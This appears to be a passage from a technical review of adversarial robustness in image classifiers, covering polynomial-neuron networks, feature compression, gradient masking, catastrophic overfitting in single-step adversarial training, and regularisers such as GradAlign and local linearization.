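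Min and Vidal prove that the classifier with one polynomial neuron per cluster withstands nearly every perturbation up to this limit when p is at least 2 and the noise is small. They conjecture that gradient flow finds such a classifier for p from 3 up to some maximum, but they prove only part of its early behaviour, for a training set made up of the cluster means. A full proof may now exist, since *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later paper on the same kind of data, titled *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*.

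In simulations, Min and Vidal trained 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁷. The neurons learned the two class averages with p = 1 and all ten cluster means with p = 3. The p = 3 network was much more robust to Euclidean PGD attacks.

They also trained networks with ordinary initial weights to tell even from odd MNIST digits, then tested them with a multi-step ℓ∞ attack. Robustness again rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than with the ReLU. However, the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

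A single gradient step would be a poor test of these networks. At a cluster mean, the neurons for the other clusters have zero pre-activation, where the polynomial's slope is also zero for p > 1. The gradient therefore involves only the input's own cluster, and following it can bring the output to zero but not below. The robustness theorem is stronger evidence than resistance to FGSM because it covers every direction.

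Li and colleagues keep the ReLU but label each training example by its cluster instead of its class. They prove that a network trained on these labels learns the clusters separately, and that combining its outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier robust to perturbations of order √d. In their experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also improved robustness.

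### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

Training can also leave part of the initial randomness in place. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proof by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that two-layer networks are fragile after training on low-dimensional data. When the data lie in a linear subspace, the networks are fragile because the part of each neuron's incoming weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir used the same fact to prove near-linearity.

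At an input in the subspace, only the part of a neuron's weights that lies in the subspace determines whether the neuron is on. The perpendicular part of the input gradient is therefore still a sum of random vectors. Its Euclidean length is about 0.7 if the weights are initialized as in the random model, the outgoing weights are fixed, half the neurons are on, and the subspace has 100 of 3,072 dimensions.

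Even if training raises the output to 5, moving an input of length 55 about 7 units in this perpendicular direction would cancel that output to first order. The corresponding sign step is also small, with ε about 0.16, because a random vector is spread over all the coordinates. If the incoming weights started ten times smaller, this part of the gradient would be ten times smaller too. FGSM uses the full gradient, which also has a component within the subspace, so the perpendicular part alone doesn't determine the effect of its step.

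### The feature-compression account

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by noting that a perturbation aligned with a linear function's weights changes its output more than a random one does. Gao and colleagues object that the best possible classifier also has such a gap, so the gap can't explain why neural networks do worse. They compare how far an input must move, in the worst case, to change each classifier's prediction.

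Gao and colleagues first consider d random Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, each in its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest training input withstands perturbations of length up to about √(d/2). They prove that a network that outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others at every training input fails under a perturbation of constant length. They state the theorem for a network with a hidden activation, but their proof treats the network as linear.

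A linear score that is zero on all the other training inputs can use only the component of its own input that is perpendicular to them. With d − 1 other inputs, this component lies along a single direction and typically has length about 1, while the whole input has length √d. The network therefore relies on one weak feature, and an attacker needs to change little else.

The result depends heavily on having as many training inputs as dimensions. With d/2 inputs, the perpendicular component has length about √(d/2). The smallest-weight linear network that fits these data then withstands a perturbation of about 0.5√d, not far below the nearest-input classifier's 0.71√d.

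Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, allow 2ᵈ inputs, each a random matrix times a list of d signs, with the last sign as the label. The two classes are at least a constant times √d apart, but a linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 according to the last sign again fails under a perturbation of constant length. The predicted compression closely matched the measured value in nine of ten trained linear networks with d = 12. The tenth didn't meet a condition that the prediction requires.

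For nonlinear networks, the 2026 theorem concerns two nearby points and the scores of two classes. To first order, an attacker can give the first point the second point's scores by moving it by only the part of the difference between the points that lies in the plane spanned by the two scores' gradients. This holds for any function that is close enough to linear at that scale. The theorem doesn't establish how small the part in the plane is for a trained ReLU network.

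Gao and colleagues also compare two paths from an input x. One runs straight to the nearest input of another class, and the other follows the gradient. If the gradient has about the same norm along both paths and makes a large angle with the straight one, the gradient path produces the same change in scores over a shorter distance. Following that path requires recomputing the gradient continuously, so the argument supports a multi-step Euclidean attack rather than FGSM. If the gradient changes direction before a sign step from x ends, the step could still leave the scores unchanged or move them the wrong way.

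## Single-step adversarial training: when the step stops working

Adversarial training on FGSM examples can produce a network on which a full FGSM step no longer raises the loss, although smaller steps and multi-step attacks still make it misclassify inputs.

Ideally, each training update would lower the highest loss in the attack box. Finding that maximum takes a lot of computation, so FGSM training lowers the loss at x' = x + ε·sign(∇L) instead. Because x' depends on the network's own gradient, training can lower this loss in two ways. It can lower the loss throughout the box, or it can change the gradient at x so that the step ends at a point where the loss is low. Only the first is possible for a linear classifier with two classes, because the step always ends at the corner of the box with the highest loss.

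In the |x₁ − x₂| network, for example, a step of ε = 1 from (0.5, 0) ends at a loss of 0.201, while the worst loss in the box is 0.693. A network with a margin of 0.5 everywhere in that box would have a loss of 0.474 there. The first network would therefore have the lower FGSM training loss, although its worst-case loss is higher.

### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call the second option a degenerate minimum of the training problem. They compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The result is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist near x but the gradient at x is a poor guide to them.

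One study compared two versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, one trained normally and the other trained on single-step attacks of size up to 16/256. It tested both with Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. On 1,000 test images, one step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the normally trained network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. A flatter loss can't explain the drop, because the adversarially trained network had the larger average gradient norm, 0.17 compared with 0.10.

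An attacker can get around the masking by moving the input a short distance in a random direction before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the attack size for a step with random signs and the other half for the gradient step.

| Attack of size 16/256 | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
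| Random move, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, adding a random first move more than doubles the error rate. It also helps the attacker more than adding a first step that follows the gradient.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. Those computed on the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those computed on the trained version gave it 31.1%. The trained network's gradient now produced weaker perturbations, so the network had not simply learned to withstand strong ones.

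In ensemble adversarial training, some of the training perturbations come from other networks with fixed weights, so training can't weaken them. With two different ensembles, a single step reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The trained networks resisted perturbations transferred from other networks better than before, but iterative attacks that used their own gradients still succeeded.

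### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) saw accuracy under PGD fall to zero within a couple of epochs and named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
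|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start is a point drawn uniformly from the attack box. Training takes the gradient step from there and clips the result back to the box. This made single-step training competitive with PGD training in about 12 minutes instead of 69, but only for moderate step sizes. Early stopping checks whether the collapse has begun by running a short PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch.

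Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy under both attacks during such a collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about as high as on unaltered images. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so a single step had raised the loss nearly as much as many steps. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same sequence in a wider residual network, where the two losses were similar early in training and far apart later.

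The collapse does not always happen. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with random-start FGSM and with PGD, then measured their exact robustness using the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, the solver certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 6/255, with 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%. They did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

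### What happens between x and the end of the step

Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations lay further inside the box on a collapsed network than on a robust one. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined intermediate step sizes along the FGSM direction. A collapsed network classified images correctly after the full step but misclassified them after smaller steps. Kim, Lee and Lee call this decision boundary distortion and trace it to training only on perturbations of the maximum size. Their remedy checks several step sizes for each image and trains on the smallest one that the network misclassifies.

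*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that, after a collapse, smaller perturbations could do more harm than larger ones. It suggests that new decision boundaries form around the perturbed training points, so the network classifies those points correctly but not the area around them.

This pattern agrees with Dou and colleagues' theorem on fixed activation patterns, which covers every ReLU network, regardless of training method. Below the stability radius, the step can't lower the loss, even in a collapsed network. Beyond it, the loss can peak and then fall before the step reaches 8/255. Training on full steps doesn't use the loss at smaller steps, so it does nothing to lower a peak there. The results would contradict the theorem only if the loss fell while every neuron kept its sign, and no such fall is reported for these experiments.

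The same disagreement between gradients gives an early warning of the collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses a multi-step attack that repeatedly moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner indicated by the latest gradient signs. The perturbation approaches a corner and becomes long if successive gradients agree, but stays short if they disagree, because the moves partly cancel. During FGSM training at 8/255, the average length fell along with accuracy under PGD. Two steps of the attack could detect the collapse, although they fooled the network only 16% of the time.

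### When nearby gradients stop agreeing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the agreement directly. Gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is drawn uniformly from the attack box and the cosine is that of the angle between the two gradients. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both inputs, and 0 means that the two are at right angles. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment on test images fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

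A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much alignment FGSM needs. At any point along the step, the loss is still rising if the gradient there makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the sign vector α. If the entries of the gradient at x look like independent Gaussians, that gradient already makes an angle of about 37 degrees with α. The gradient can therefore turn by up to 53 degrees before the loss can start to fall, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.60. In general, the loss must rise over the whole step if the cosine along the way stays above

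√(1 − ‖g‖₁²/(d‖g‖₂²)),

where g is the gradient at x and d the number of inputs.

An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, well within this limit, and 0.05 to 87 degrees, far outside it. The comparison is only indicative, because the measured values are averages over random points, and Melamed and colleagues found that gradients change more along the gradient's own direction than along random ones.

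Alignment is high at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and no biases, alignment is at least 0.5 for any ε once the numbers of filters and image patches are large enough. The earlier calculation for very wide random networks, where at most half of the neurons switch, gave the same factor of one half. Their 18-layer network started at 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good training attack at first, and it fails only after training has changed the weights.

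### One filter is enough

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

The Laplace filter does so much damage because, by the formula for the stability radius, its neurons lie much closer to switching than those of an averaging filter. A standard Laplace filter has a weight of 4 at its centre and −1 at each of the four neighbouring pixels. On a patch of uniform brightness the weights cancel and leave only the bias, but a perturbation of size ε can change the output by up to 8ε. A filter that averages nine pixels responds to the full brightness of the patch, and the same perturbation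 changes its output by at most ε.

If the network had only this one filter, with equal outgoing weights at every position, the cosine between the gradients at x and x + η would be

(positions on at both inputs) / √(positions on at x × positions on at x + η).

In the trained network, the Laplace neurons were mostly off at x, and noise turned on nearly half of them. If 5 of 100 positions are on at x and 50 are on after the noise, the cosine is at most 0.32. The filter and its outgoing weights also grew during training until they dominated the network's gradient. Making a filter larger increases the effect of each switch, though it does not by itself move the filter's neurons closer to switching. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

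### Bounding the departure from linearity

Gradient alignment compares only directions. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compare the loss itself with its tangent at x. For any perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) − L(x) = δ·∇L + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L].

The bracket is the departure from the tangent. Let γ be its largest absolute value anywhere in the attack box. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

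|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L| + γ.

Qin and colleagues use this as an upper limit on what an attack can do. The same identity also gives a lower limit for FGSM, whose first-order gain is ε‖∇L‖₁:

L(x') − L(x) ≥ ε‖∇L‖₁ − γ.

The step therefore raises the loss whenever γ is below ε‖∇L‖₁. Since no perturbation in the box can raise the loss by more than ε‖∇L‖₁ + γ, the loss after the FGSM step is within 2γ of the highest loss in the box. Both results hold however many neurons switch, and they require a gradient only at x.

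The condition is stricter than necessary because γ measures how far the loss departs from its tangent in either direction, while the step can fail only if the loss falls below the tangent. A linear classifier can have a large γ even though the step never fails on it, as in the earlier example of a confident classifier whose loss rose far more than the tangent predicted. Replacing γ with the largest departure below the tangent keeps the lower limit valid and guarantees that the step raises a linear classifier's loss.

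Nobody can compute γ exactly for a large network, so Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to search for the loss's largest departure from its tangent. Such a search can miss the maximum, so a small measured γ is evidence of near-linearity rather than proof. They trained wide 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with between 1 and 16 PGD steps per training example. With one or two steps, γ was around 10. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the tangent was useless as an approximation. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1.

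Under the strongest attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy, and the others had about 46%. Two steps can be enough under other conditions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 48.43% at 8/255 with two-step PGD training, and suggest that their learning-rate schedule, optimiser and step size explain the difference. Their two-step training became unreliable at 16/255.

### Training the loss to stay linear

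GradAlign, a regulariser by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. The alignment is computed using one random point per image. The next table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | 8/255: no attack | 8/255: under PGD | 16/255: no attack | 16/255: under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
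| FGSM from a random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, GradAlign was the only single-step method that avoided the collapse. The stronger AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 20.56%, so evaluating with PGD overstates its robustness. GradAlign also makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient, which cancels much of the time saved by taking one step. At 8/255, two-step PGD training did slightly better than GradAlign without any regulariser.

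Qin and colleagues penalise the two terms of their inequality instead. For each training image they search for the perturbation δ with the largest departure from the tangent, then add

λγ + μ|δ·∇L|

to the ordinary loss, where λ and μ set the weight of each term. With two search steps, and only the γ term, this gave 44.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, while ordinary adversarial training with two steps gave zero.

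On ImageNet at 4/255, the full method reached 47.0% accuracy under attack with two steps in 7 hours, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps in 36 hours. At 16/255, both methods reached about 6%, and the regulariser lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points. These networks used softplus, a smooth approximation to the ReLU, so they have no strictly linear regions.

Later regularisers reduce the computation needed for the search. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the departure at the FGSM point, the only place where training needs the tangent to be right. Rocamora and colleagues draw two random points from the box and a random mixing weight, then penalise the squared difference between the loss at the mixture and the same mixture of the two losses. This difference is zero if the loss is linear, and computing it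 takes no input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured this squared difference on 10,000 ImageNet images and found it about a hundred times smaller in robustly trained networks than in an ordinary one.

### Disagreement about the random start

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start works by making the training perturbations more diverse, since FGSM alone produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations moved to the corners. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners alone is enough if they are well chosen.

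They propose that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping removes part of the step, and by their formula for the average squared length, a step of 10/255 from a random start is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The tangent is more accurate over a shorter step. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% when stopped early, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

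A later method, N-FGSM, is hard to reconcile with this account. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM as using stronger perturbations and omitting the clipping. Independent noise plus a full step is longer on average than the step alone, so N-FGSM can't be avoiding the collapse by shortening the perturbation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise report that one can drop GradAlign's alignment term and keep only the noise added to the image. Misaligned gradients may still cause FGSM to fail in these cases, and noise may be another way to prevent them.

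*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start matters because it lets a network recover once overfitting begins. To test this, the paper used FGSM training without a random start and added a few batches of PGD training whenever overfitting appeared. The network overfitted and recovered several times and kept its robustness, whereas random-start training failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that the random start only delays the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

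### Disagreement about the cause

One explanation is that particular training images cause the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 by gradient norm and found that, as the step grew, training on the images with large gradients collapsed first. It proposes adapting the step size to prevent this. But a large norm is unlikely to be the whole cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised the gradient's norm during FGSM training, which prevented the collapse at 8/255 but gave erratic results at 16/255, where accuracy under PGD averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. GradAlign, which does not depend on the norm, was stable at both sizes.

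The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for images on which the FGSM step lowers the loss, which it calls abnormal adversarial examples. By the fixed-pattern theorem, the step must have switched at least one neuron on each of these images. A few appear before the collapse, while the network is still robust to multi-step attacks, so the step's failure is an early sign of the collapse as well as a result of it. The thesis adds a penalty based on how the network treats these examples and reports that it prevents the collapse with almost no extra computation.

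*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to the participation ratio, which measures how many coordinates carry most of the gradient. The remedy in its title changes the norm of the attack and adds no noise. The angle calculation above gives one reason concentration could matter. If a tenth of the pixels carry almost all of the gradient in equal shares, the cosine needed to guarantee a rise in the loss increases from 0.60 to 0.95. A sign step still moves the other nine-tenths of the pixels by the full ε, and their gradient entries are so close to zero that even a small turn of the gradient can make those moves lower the loss.

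*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) puts catastrophic overfitting in the same category as backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data, and the network learns to give a certain answer whenever the trigger appears. On this account, the network learns to recognise the adversarial perturbation as a trigger. This would fit the jump in FGSM accuracy to 86.7%, since FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label and can pass information about that label to the network. It fits the earlier ImageNet results less well, because Step-LL doesn't use the true label, and the perturbations from the trained Inception network were also weak against networks that had never seen them in training.

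*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual drift of the weights that does not show up in the training loss. Gradual drift would be compatible with a sudden collapse if alignment stays high until the weights cross some threshold. Researchers are also still proposing remedies. *SORA* (2026) proposes using second-order information in the training attacks, and sorts earlier methods by whether they add randomness, adapt the step size or follow some other strategy. Several of these methods prevent the collapse in the published tests but rest on incompatible explanations, so a method's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.
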